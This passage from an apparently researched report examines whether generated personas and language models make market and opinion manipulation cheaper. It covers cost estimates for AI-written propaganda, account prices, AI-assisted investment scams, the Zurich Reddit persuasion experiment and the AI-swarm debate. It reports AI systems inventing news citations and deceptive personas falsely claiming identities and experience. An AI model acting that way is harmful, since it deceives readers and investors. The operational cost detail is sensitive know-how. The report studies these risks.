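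A fake poll could also do harm without moving a price. The traders who favored Hong were wrong, and anyone who thought so could have made money by buying Crowley's contracts. A poll that put Crowley 23 points behind gave those people a reason to doubt themselves. Nobody has shown that the poll stopped anyone from trading, but if it had, the missing trades would not show up as a price change.

The polls spread without sockpuppets because real campaigns and popular accounts had their own reasons to share them. In 1999, a well-placed forged news story raised PairGain's stock price in a similar way. Schemes like these need one convincing document and some careless readers with large audiences, so cheaper fake accounts would add little.

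### Rumors that follow the odds

Prediction markets could also encourage false news in a more diffuse way, by giving people a financial stake in particular rumors. Alethea, a company that sells services for monitoring online narratives, looked for examples in *Manufactured Odds* (2026) by comparing the odds in several markets with the number of related posts on social media.

It found about 1,500 posts between November 2025 and April 2026 that falsely claimed the food company Beyond Meat had filed for bankruptcy. The posts spiked in late March, at the same time as Polymarket's odds of a bankruptcy. However, Beyond Meat also released its quarterly earnings then, which could explain both spikes.

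In a second example, Alethea counted about 1,600 posts alleging that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, was stepping down. The posts spiked in November 2025, when the odds were highest. In April 2026, Apple announced that he would step down in September. Most of the posts were premature, but a trader who dismissed them as manipulation would have lost money.

Alethea does not claim that the markets caused the posts or the other way round. It describes some of the videos as AI-generated "slop", but does not show that the people who made them held any contracts. Websites funded by advertising would publish stories about Cook's departure anyway, because people click on them.

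### News accounts linked to Polymarket

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University found false news more directly linked to a prediction market. CJR's *Polymarket Affiliates Are Spreading Misinformation on X* (2026) describes at least eleven X accounts that presented themselves as sources of news or updates and were listed as Polymarket affiliates or mentioned working with the company. Together they drew more than three times as many impressions (displays of a post on someone's screen) as Polymarket's official account.

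Many of the accounts posted claims that were false or lacked context. One account misleadingly claimed that Donald Trump was considering eliminating NASA, in a post that drew more than 20 million impressions. His administration had proposed deep cuts to the agency, but there were no reports that he would close it. Another account cited an industry report to claim that over 70 percent of licensed US realtors had sold no homes in the previous year. In that report, only 5 percent of active realtors had made no transactions.

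The Tow Center chose accounts for their link to Polymarket and gave examples of errors they made. It did not check a random sample of posts, so its findings do not show how often the accounts were wrong or whether they were less accurate than other popular news accounts on X.

It is also unclear what Polymarket paid for. The accounts may have received direct payments, commissions for referring customers, or nothing. The company confirmed receiving the Tow Center's questions but did not answer them. The false claims did not necessarily relate to any bet. Kalshi also has paid partnerships with news accounts, but it dropped its affiliate badges in February 2026. A spokesperson said the company wanted to avoid any association with something that might move a market.

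Most of these accounts openly display a Polymarket badge, so they are not sockpuppets. One had posted updates on the war in Ukraine before its owner sold it and it took a name that includes Polymarket's, so some followers may not have realized who was now behind it. The only evidence of AI use is that one account linked to a website with several stories that a detection program classified as entirely machine-written.

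### Errors in Polymarket's own summaries

Polymarket has itself published false news written by AI. Some of its market pages include a timeline of events that supposedly explain the price. CJR's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) reports that the Tow Center downloaded all of the timelines in markets with at least $1 million at stake, collecting more than 65,000 entries from 152 markets.

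One entry in the market on the 2028 presidential election stated that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president. A later entry reported that her price had collapsed by 40 percent because she had run short of campaign money. She had not announced a campaign, and both entries cited the Associated Press with links to pages that do not exist. The Tow Center sent the agency 353 such links from its sample, and an agency spokesperson confirmed that none led to a genuine story.

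If each of those links appeared in one entry, they would account for about half a percent of the total. The real error rate is probably higher, because the count covers only invented links to a single news agency. The Tow Center also found real articles credited to the wrong outlet and summaries with factual errors. It did not estimate how many entries contained errors, but found that the errors were concentrated in election markets.

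These errors look like ordinary language model mistakes, which can occur without an operator planting them, but they could still give traders a false explanation for a price move, as planted messages could. Because the price did change, an explanation based on a false event may look more credible than a stranger's comment. Polymarket labels the feature experimental and says it plays no role in resolution. The Tow Center did not measure whether anyone traded because of an entry.

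In May 2026, an entry in a Polymarket timeline said that the Financial Times had reported a deal between the United States and Iran. The real article said only that the two countries were "edging closer", and Trump put the chances at 50/50. The entry linked to a site in a well-documented pro-Russian propaganda network, which had rewritten the article's cautious wording to report a finished deal. The Tow Center counted more than a thousand citations of this network across Polymarket, dozens of them attributed to other news outlets, such as Reuters.

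There is no evidence that the network was trying to influence Polymarket, but the case shows that false stories can reach traders through the exchange's own pages. An operator who got a story into a timeline would not need a crowd of accounts to repeat it. It is unknown how reliably anyone could do this.

### Staged winning bets

The clearest case of people posing as independent users involved real college students. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that they had posted videos of themselves winning money on Polymarket without disclosing that the company was paying them. Techdirt's *Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth* (2026) summarizes the investigation.

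The Journal found more than 1,100 videos by several creators. In 70 percent of them, nobody had placed the bet, although the videos showed winnings of $1.9 million. Some used faked or outdated news coverage to make a losing bet look like a winning one. These bets appeared to win about $1 million but would have lost $166,000. According to the Journal, Polymarket had set up an imitation of its own website, which the creators used. Creators said that Polymarket reviewed the videos before they were posted and asked for new ones if the fakery was too obvious.

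The videos were advertisements for the exchange and did not try to move any particular price. The creators were real people showing their own faces, and the reporting does not mention AI. A language model could have written their scripts, but that would have saved little, since Polymarket was paying for believable people on camera.

A resident of Washington, D.C., has since filed a proposed class action over the videos, and the case moved to federal court in September 2026. According to Law360's *Polymarket Accused Of Using Fake Wins To Woo US Users*, the suit alleges that Polymarket used the videos to get around a settlement that barred it from advertising to Americans.

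## What a generated persona costs

Polymarket paid real people to pose as lucky strangers. Generated personas need no actors, but their operator still has to pay for text and accounts, keep the accounts active, and spend time running them. Language models most directly reduce the cost of text, and a 2023 formula can be used to estimate the saving.

### The price of a post in 2023

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared two ways of producing propaganda posts. Either people write every post, or a language model drafts posts and people check them. The formula uses five quantities:

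- *w* is the worker's hourly wage.
- *L* is the number of posts a worker can write in an hour.
- α is how many times faster a worker can obtain and check a draft than write a post.
- *IC* is the inference cost, the price of running the model to produce one draft.
- *p* is the share of drafts good enough to post, perhaps after a light edit.

A post written by a person costs *w* / *L*, the hourly wage divided by the number of posts written per hour. Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour from job ads and press reports, mostly about the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation. Reported output ranged from 5 to 25 posts an hour. A post could therefore cost from 6 cents to $1.91, and the average over the whole range was 44 cents.

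With a model, a worker gets through α × *L* drafts in an hour, so checking one costs *w* / (α × *L*), and producing it costs *IC*. Since only a share *p* of the drafts is usable, the operator needs 1 / *p* drafts per post. The model saves money when

(*w* / (α × *L*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w* / *L*

Suppose that α is 5, half of the drafts are usable, and each draft costs 1 cent to generate. Checking a draft costs 44 / 5 = 8.8 cents, which brings the total to 9.8 cents per draft. The operator needs two drafts per post, so each post costs about 20 cents, less than half the price of a handwritten one. With the same α and *IC*, using the model would save money as long as at least 22 percent of its drafts were usable. Across all the values Musser tried, the average threshold was about 25 percent.

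Companies that sell access to models can raise this cost by cutting off customers who misuse them. Musser assumes that the operator loses between half an hour and two hours of work with each cutoff, worth $6.84 on average. In the example above, the whole saving would disappear if the company caught about 1.8 percent of drafts. But operators can run an open model on their own computers, where no company monitors them. Musser estimates that a propagandist could save about $3 million over ten million posts with an unmonitored model whose drafts were usable 75 percent of the time. If an open model's drafts were usable 70 percent of the time, monitoring the better model could reduce that saving by at most about $740,000, because the propagandist would switch to the open one.

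Stock schemes are much smaller. At a saving of 24 cents a post, 600 posts save $144.

### The price of a post in 2026

Companies charge for language models by the *token*, a word or piece of a word. Musser assumed that a post was 40 tokens long and did not count the text the model had to read first. To join a discussion as a persona, the model has to read the thread and the persona's profile. The table assumes 2,000 tokens of reading and 200 of writing per draft. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes the GPT models, and DeepSeek is a Chinese competitor.

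| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | One draft | One post, with a person checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.03 cents | 17.7 cents |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.14 / $0.57 | 0.04 cents | 17.7 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | 0.6 cents | 18.8 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | 2.4 cents | 22.4 cents |

The prices for Sol and Astra come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and OpenAI lists Luna as its cheapest model. The DeepSeek prices are the off-peak rates of 1 and 4 yuan reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026), converted at 7 yuan to the dollar. The last column uses Musser's wages and the values from the example, with α at 5 and half of the drafts usable.

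The most expensive model costs 80 times as much per draft as the cheapest, but when a person checks the drafts, the price of a post differs by less than 5 cents. Almost all of that price is the checker's wage. Better models help mainly because fewer of their drafts are unusable. If 95 percent of Sol's drafts were usable, a post would cost about 10 cents, including more than 9 cents for checking.

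### Human review

An operator saves far more by no longer checking posts than by switching to a cheaper model. The formula leaves out losses from a bad post once it is online. Musser notes that networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message in 2023. Presumably, nobody had read the posts before they went out.

*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes 37 generated personas that posed as potential victims and waited for scammers to contact them. Over seven weeks, their conversations averaged 44 messages, and the longest lasted 46 days. The language model cost at most about $2 a day, so the personas' more than 10,000 messages cost at most about $98 in total, or less than a cent each.

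People approved the first ten exchanges with each contact and checked the conversation again after every ten further messages from the scammer. They did this partly to make sure that the team was not deceiving an innocent person, which would not concern a dishonest operator. But unlike readers of a message board, scammers have a strong incentive to keep a conversation going even if the other person seems a little odd.

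*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people trust such a persona. For a week, 22 participants chatted with two partners, one human and one a language model, and were told that both were people. They trusted the model significantly more. Its requests had a compliance rate of 46 percent, against 18 percent for the human's. The sample is small, and friendly chat is very different from an argument about a company's finances, but the result gives no reason to think that a person has to write or approve every message.

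How much review is worth paying for probably depends on the venue. On a busy stock board, a clumsy post soon scrolls out of sight. On Metaculus, or in a dispute over how a market should resolve, readers look for mistakes, and one invented fact could discredit a persona that took months to build. Reviewing one post in ten and publishing the rest unread would cost about 1.5 cents a post with GPT-6.2 Sol.

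### Accounts

Most large platforms ask new users to enter a code sent by text message. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for people who want many accounts. Researchers at the University of Cambridge track the sellers' prices in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI). *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the first year of results.

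The team identified seventeen sellers and ranked them by web traffic. For more than 500 platforms and almost every country, a program collects prices and the number of codes in stock from a few of the largest sellers. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, each average gives more weight to offers with more codes in stock, so a cheap offer with few codes barely affects it.

From July 2024 to July 2025, an SMS verification code cost an average of 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia. It cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo ID, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Across all countries, a code averaged 10 cents for X or Instagram, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Country and platform can combine to raise the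 price, and a US number for WhatsApp cost about $3, The Jerusalem Post reported.

In the month before 61 national elections, the price of an account rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link on platforms like Facebook and Instagram. They think this is because Telegram and WhatsApp show a user's phone number, so someone who wants to look like a local voter needs a local number, while a Facebook account registered in one country can post about an election in another. This makes sense, but the prices don't show who was buying, and ordinary scammers may also be busier before elections. The rise would hardly matter to a buyer, adding about $150 to the price of a thousand WhatsApp accounts.

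These are list prices, and the codes do not always work. The researchers succeeded in verifying US Facebook accounts 21 percent of the time with one large seller and over 90 percent with another. If buyers also pay for failed codes, a price of 26 cents per code works out to between 29 cents and $1.24 per verified account. A working code only opens the account, and WhatsApp says that it also screens users by "technical and behavioral signals", so some accounts will not last long.

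Established accounts cost more. For *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024), Beluri, Stivala and colleagues collected 38,253 advertisements for accounts between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $14 for a Facebook account, $17 for X, $298 for Instagram, $755 for TikTok and $759 for YouTube. Many accounts came with followers, and the median X account that advertised its follower count had about 3,000. Over 70 percent of the accounts the researchers could date were less than about three and a half years old.

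Asking prices are a poor guide to what people pay. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of repurposed YouTube accounts, found 25,404 listings for social media accounts on one marketplace, with an average asking price of about $14,400. It found only 1,590 sales with a disclosed amount, totaling $1.16 million, or about $730 each. A few extremely expensive listings explain much of the gap. Prices per follower also vary widely. Miguel and Grégoire describe a Spanish politician who paid €200 for a Twitter account with 3,000 followers, and a seller who asked $580 for a Facebook page with about 60,000.

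None of these studies separates the price of an account's age from the price of its followers. An operator on a message board mainly needs an account that does not look new, and the X and Facebook prices suggest that such an account costs tens of dollars at most.

Opening a second account on Kalshi or at a brokerage requires a second legal identity, which a text-message code cannot supply. Former workers in romance-scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that scammers often set up dating and social media profiles with IDs costing $70 to $100, roughly 300 times the average price of a US text-message code. None of this report's sources gives a price for an identity that would pass an exchange's checks.

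### Text was cheap in 1999 too

One of Jonathan Lebed's rounds of 300 messages would have cost $132 to write at 44 cents a post, roughly 1 percent of the profit on his least profitable trade. All his messages together would have cost at most about $2,900, or 1 percent of his total profit. The NEI Webworld group's 500 messages would have cost $220, compared with a profit of about $364,000.

The true cost was even lower, because Lebed posted copies of a single message. Musser's 44-cent figure reflects some copying, since it is based on what propaganda workers produced in a shift.

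Generic comments were already cheap before ChatGPT became popular. COTSI cites a study from 2022 and 2023 in which €10 bought 200 comments from a seller of fake engagement. That is about 5 cents per comment, including the accounts, or about a ninth of Musser's estimate for a handwritten post.

Cheaper text matters more when the profit is small. In Frieder and Zittrain's study of stock spam, a spammer who put $1,000 into each campaign would have made about $43 per campaign before transaction costs. That would pay for fewer than 100 posts at 44 cents each, or about 1,800 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price. Language models could therefore make some schemes worthwhile that used to be too small, but $43 is still a poor return on the effort of choosing and trading a stock.

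### What cheap text adds

Lebed's copied messages worked, but anyone who compared two of them could see they were identical. Musser considers copied text a key way of identifying coordinated accounts and therefore thinks the formula understates the benefit of a language model. A model can write 300 different messages for almost the same price as one message repeated 300 times.

Posting in another language used to require people who spoke it. Musser notes that stilted phrasing and badly translated idioms often gave foreign propagandists away. Models rarely make such mistakes, though in 2023 they could still struggle to imitate how people talk in a small community, such as a board for penny-stock traders with its own slang and running jokes.

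Models also make conversation cheap. When a skeptic questioned the NEI takeover, one of the men had to be at a keyboard with a story ready. A generated persona could answer every skeptic at any hour. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), researchers ran 228 conversations with each of several models, in which the model replied five times to a simulated user who tried to sway it. The replies cost an estimated $2.67 in total with the cheapest model and $28.70 with the most expensive, or between 1 and 13 cents per conversation.

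Language models save the most on upkeep. An account with a year of posts about baseball, earnings reports and the occasional bad trade looks more like a person than a new account that only praises one stock. Each persona needs a character and then has to keep posting. Research on simulated survey respondents has measured the cost of creating the character. *MetaPersona* (2026) reports a cost of about $8.52 for 1,000 written backstories, less than a cent each. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports about 30 cents each for more detailed profiles.

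| Posts | Written by people | Drafted by a model, checked by a person | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of 300 | $132 | $53 | $0.09 to $7 |
| 30 personas, one post a day for 180 days (5,400) | $2,376 | $954 | $2 to $130 |

The middle column uses GPT-6 Luna with half of its drafts usable, and the last column gives the range from Luna to GPT-6.2 Astra. The saving is at most $132 on a single round of messages, but with any of these models it exceeds $2,200 over six months of upkeep, almost a tenth of what Lebed made on an average stock.

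For one person working alone, time may matter more than money. Writing 5,400 posts by hand takes 360 hours at 15 posts an hour, the middle of Musser's range. Checking a model's drafts instead takes 144 hours if half are usable. An operator who skips the checking mostly has to set up the personas and deal with those that get blocked.

*IO Factory* (2026), which simulates influence campaigns, and *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) both describe the main change AI brings to propaganda as a shift from bursts of posts to large numbers of personas that stay in a community for a long time and adapt to it. These are arguments about what has become possible. *IO Factory* represents its audience with simulated variables, so its results cannot show how far such personas would sway real people.

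A pump and dump may not need that patience, since Lebed and the NEI group both sold within days of their first posts. Maintaining an account seems more useful where the regulars know one another or questions stay open for months, as on forecasting sites and in the threads where UMA's voters discuss disputes. On a stock board, an old account would help mainly with readers who check a poster's history.

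### Capital and the risk of getting caught

Musser's formula covers only the production of posts. Musser adds that running many fake accounts often costs more than writing for them. CSET, the Georgetown University research center that published Musser's own summary, explains that catching a post on a social network does not change what it cost to write. However, the operator loses the account and any months of upkeep put into it.

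A market manipulator also needs money to trade with, which is the largest item missing from the cost of a persona. Lebed's 18,000 shares of Man Sang cost up to $36,000, more than 250 times the price of a round of handwritten messages. Moving JD Vance's price on Kalshi by 3 cents would have taken about $30,000. The manipulator gets most of the money back if all goes well, but needs to have it first, and a language model does not supply it.

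Gressel and colleagues found that in one division of about 300 people at a scam compound in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff, many of them trafficked, handled the first contact and the weeks of chat. If models did all of that work, the division would still need about 40 people to manage the operation, run its technology, and take and launder the victims' money. A stock scheme needs far less conversation, so a model would probably replace a smaller share of its work.

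The saving on text is also small next to the cost of getting caught. A free and perfect language model would have saved Lebed about $2,900. He handed over $285,000, so raising his chance of being caught by about one percentage point would have cancelled the saving.

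## What generated personas have done so far

Most documented investment frauds that use generated personas avoid real markets. The operators show victims an invented price and keep their deposits, so they don't have to move a stock's price or find strangers willing to buy it. Whether generated personas could move a real price depends on how well they persuade people and how many people they reach, and researchers have measured persuasion far better than reach.

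### OPCOPRO

In October 2025, the security company Check Point found an investment scam built around a fake company called OPCOPRO, and published its findings in January 2026. Some victims received a text message that seemed to come from a well-known financial firm and promised a return of more than 70 percent on a stock. Others came through Google ads or Telegram. A link led to a WhatsApp group with about 90 members and two supposed experts, who wrote in fluent Hebrew, the victims' language.

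Each day after the market closed, the experts posted a table of profitable trades. The other members responded with enthusiasm, and nobody ever disagreed. Some members also wrote to newcomers privately, describing their own profits. According to Check Point, these people did not exist. Their phone numbers were unreachable and belonged to internet phone services, and their profile pictures appeared nowhere else online. One of the group's trades was at a price the stock never reached that day.

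After several weeks, the experts offered access to an app that supposedly used AI to earn 370 to 700 percent within a few months. Google and Apple carried it in their app stores. The app could not trade and only displayed what the operators' server sent. Victims uploaded a photo of an identity document, then deposited money or cryptocurrency.

Check Point inferred the use of AI from what the group posted, because it did not see the operators' computers. Some messages switched languages in the middle of a sentence or contained stray Arabic or English fragments. The writers made no typos, used no slang and replied instantly. Some market claims contradicted real data, as claims made up by a language model might. The experts' portraits had the unnatural lighting and symmetry of generated images.

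These signs make it likely that software wrote or translated many of the messages. They are weaker evidence for the more important claim, that language models ran the 90 characters with little human help. A person pasting text from a translation program could leave the same stray fragments, and fraudsters faked trades long before language models existed. Check Point hedged the claim about language models with "we assess", but Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Truman Show Operation Industrializes Investment Fraud* stated as fact that the members were AI-generated. Check Point sells phone security software, which its write-up recommends against such scams, so it benefits if the threat looks new and sophisticated.

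### The Cambodian network

The evidence of AI use is stronger in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), because OpenAI could see how the scammers had used its product. Following a lead from WhatsApp, the company banned a network of ChatGPT accounts probably run from in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city known for scam compounds. The scammers used ChatGPT to create and run fake investment experts and dating profiles, and to write and translate messages to their targets. They also generated a fake cryptocurrency trading screen and forged documents such as stock-purchase confirmations. In some cases a dating persona won a target's trust and then suggested investing in cryptocurrency or gold.

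Judging by the scammers' own messages, the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. In some messages, they mention victims who lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses.

In 2026 this network was still hiring people to do the chatting, although in theory a model could do it. It used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, with free flights and meals, and to keep records of workers' debts and fines. Some conversations referred to detention and escape attempts.

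OpenAI can describe only what people do with its own models, so scammers who use open ones do not show up in its reports.

Complaints to the FBI give a rough idea of scale. Victims who complained to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud in 2025, and the bureau linked $632 million of that, about 7 percent, to AI (iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*). The FBI says its AI figures could be too low, and many victims presumably cannot tell when scammers use AI. But the figures are also a poor measure of generated personas, since a victim might mention AI only because the scammers advertised an AI trading system, as OPCOPRO's did.

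### Faked prices and real ones

The OPCOPRO operators did not need to own any shares. Because they faked the market, nobody could sell against them, and the displayed price reverted only if they wanted it to. A faked market therefore removes *K*, the loss on the position, from the condition for profitable manipulation. The remaining cost is mostly that of finding victims and talking to them, and language models make the talking cheaper.

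A pump and dump, by contrast, requires capital and enough strangers to buy the real stock through their own brokers while the operator sells.

The *ramp and dump*, a pump and dump run through private chat groups, falls between the two. The FBI's *Fraudsters Target US Stock Investors through Investment Clubs* (2025) describes criminals who secretly control a large amount of a low-priced stock, then use social media to draw people into an "investment club" on a messaging app and get them to buy the stock. The stock and its price are real. The FBI warned that some of the club's members "may be bots or fake accounts". Complaints mentioning this kind of fraud had risen by at least 300 percent from 2024, according to FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves.

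FINRA (2024) connected these clubs to AI more directly in an earlier warning to brokers, saying that criminals increasingly use generative AI to produce fraudulent media that lure people into the clubs, where they are persuaded to buy thinly traded shares. *Social Media Pump-and-Dump Investment Scam*, by the security company Group-IB, describes a similar pattern in the United States and Australia, with deepfake advertisements impersonating financial professionals. In both accounts, AI's clearest role is in the advertising, and neither establishes that language models wrote the chat messages.

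Generated personas have also promoted assets in public. Stuff, a South African technology site, reports that computer scientists found about 1,100 fake accounts on X that posted machine-written content, mostly about cryptocurrency, and liked and reposted one another's posts. This shows an attempt at promotion, but not that any coin's price moved.

A search found no public case in which generated personas were shown to have moved a real price, although it did not go through SEC or Justice Department cases. Such a case would have to show that the accounts belonged to one operator, that a model wrote their messages, and that the people who read the messages did the buying. Brokerage records can help show the last of these, as in the Lebed and NEI cases, but they do not show who or what wrote a message.

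### The Zurich experiment

The best available evidence on generated personas in an open discussion comes from an experiment on people who had not agreed to take part. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-written accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, even partly, they award it a symbol called a delta.

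*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes how they randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system. The first received only the post. The second also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's previous posts. The third was a model trained on past comments that had earned a delta. The system wrote 16 replies, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content. A semi-automated account then posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

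| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Model with personal details | 18% |
| Model with the post only | 17% |
| Model trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human members | 3% |

The personal details made almost no difference. The gap between the models and the human members is large, but the researchers did not randomly assign any posts to human writers. The human figure covers direct replies by ordinary members, some of whom presumably wrote quickly, while each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts. The researchers also skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, and most arguments about stocks or prediction markets depend on recent news. They commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because people had since deleted the rest.

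Some of the comments were persuasive because they made false claims about their writer. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?*, using data the forum's moderators had released with Reddit's permission. In 43 percent, the writer claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history, and 65 percent appealed to personal experience, which no model has. Such claims would also be useful to a stock promoter, whose personas could claim to be a nurse who has used the company's device or an engineer who has toured its factory.

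The researchers reported that no member voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. Other evidence suggests that such suspicions would not have been very accurate. In the small group chats studied in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants judged 32 percent of the AI members and 28 percent of the human members to be AI.

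The experiment caused a scandal after the moderators told the forum about it in April 2025. The researchers had informed the moderators in March, after they had finished. The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and no users had consented to take part or to have a model guess their ethnicity and politics. The Decoder reported that the model's instructions falsely claimed the users had given informed consent and told it not to worry about ethics.

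404 Media reported that the university's ethics committee had told the researchers the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but that its advice was not binding. The university later formally warned the lead researcher. It also argued that the risks had been minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The interviewee in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), an interview on research ethics, said the researchers should have asked the moderators first, as they would ask a school before studying its pupils.

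### Experiments with consent

In experiments with paid volunteers, researchers can choose a much stronger comparison group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several language models with different kinds of human persuaders. Participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. The table shows how many points further they moved toward the persuader's side than people who had chatted about something unrelated.

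| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Language models | 13.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, had been paid to research the topics, and could win up to £1,000. No human persuader did better than the models' average.

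The models' advantage came from speed and volume. They wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The number of factual claims seems to have mattered most, and it fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 under these limits. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

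An operator would therefore probably lose much of this advantage on a stock board, where most messages are short. A thread about a disputed market leaves more room for long arguments full of claims that a hurried voter will not check. But even a model limited to short messages matched some of the world's best debaters, whom few operators could have hired, for a few cents.

When the researchers surveyed participants again after 5 to 10 months, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading hardly matters in a pump and dump, which only needs people to believe something for a day, but on a forecasting question that stays open for a year, an operator would have to keep persuading people.

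### Opinions and money

An opinion on a policy costs nothing to change. An investor who is wrong loses money, and has a reason to be careful.

Some studies have tried to measure action as well as opinion. In a later experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with a language model raised the average donation by 21 pence, while a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

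However, a model's skill at changing opinions may not carry over to changing behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the system that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Packing the conversation with information worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If the same pattern holds for stocks, a generated persona would have the most success with people who were already tempted to buy.

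The experiment closest to an investment decision tested how people choose books. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalog as sponsored, then let 2,012 regular readers choose a book to keep. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books higher, 22 percent of participants chose one, about what chance would produce, compared with 61 percent when a chatbot was instructed to promote them. Fewer than one in five participants could identify which books the chatbot had favored.

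Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The chatbot changed which book people chose but did not make them value it more. That may be enough for a stock promoter, because someone who has already decided to gamble $500 on a penny stock only has to be steered to the one being promoted.

All these sums are tiny, and the participants were spending money that the researchers had just given them. In the scams, people also handed over their own savings, but only after weeks in a group where every other member agreed. A skeptic can reply on an open message board, or profit by betting against the claim in a prediction market. None of the experiments included anyone who stood to gain by contradicting the model.

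The average effect may also be the wrong thing to measure. Frieder and Zittrain estimated that a spam campaign needed about 36 buyers per million recipients, so an operator could fail to persuade almost everyone and still sell the stock. To keep a prediction market's price distorted, an operator has to convince, or at least discourage, the few traders with enough money to correct it, and those traders are probably among the hardest people to fool.

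### The debate over AI swarms

The most prominent warning about generated personas is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in *Science* by 22 researchers. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied voices, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. One person could run thousands of these agents.

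The article's main concern is false consensus. People adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think, and a swarm could enter several communities and make one view seem popular in all of them. That would undermine the independence that a crowd's judgment depends on. The article is mainly about elections, but the argument applies directly to a forecasting site, which combines many people's judgments.

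The article uses the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign as a baseline. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the campaign's posts, and a later study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The article attributes this partly to the cost and slow pace of a human operation, which AI could overcome. It does not claim that swarms have already caused the harms it describes, and says these harms depend on how platforms are designed and moderated. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper on Africa, still described swarms as a "plausible near-future escalation".

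The skeptics think the shortage of text was never the main obstacle. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that fears about AI persuasion are likely to outstrip reality, because most people will continue to see little political news and lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce at scale. They expect AI to matter more by helping groups with few resources produce content. Their paper does not respond to the *Science* article specifically, but the 2016 campaign also fits their view. If the campaign's posts reached only a small group of heavy users, better posts might have reached the same group.

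Hackenburg and colleagues, who have the strongest evidence of AI persuasion, partly agree. They point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, that platforms control access to their users, and that few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger.

The OPCOPRO case also suggests that the hard part was reaching people and gaining their trust. Its operators could apparently fill a group with 90 enthusiastic fake members, but these were useful only once real people had joined. To recruit those people, the operators relied on text messages, paid advertisements and the name of an established firm. Before asking for money, they added press releases, an official-looking company registration and an app from the official stores.

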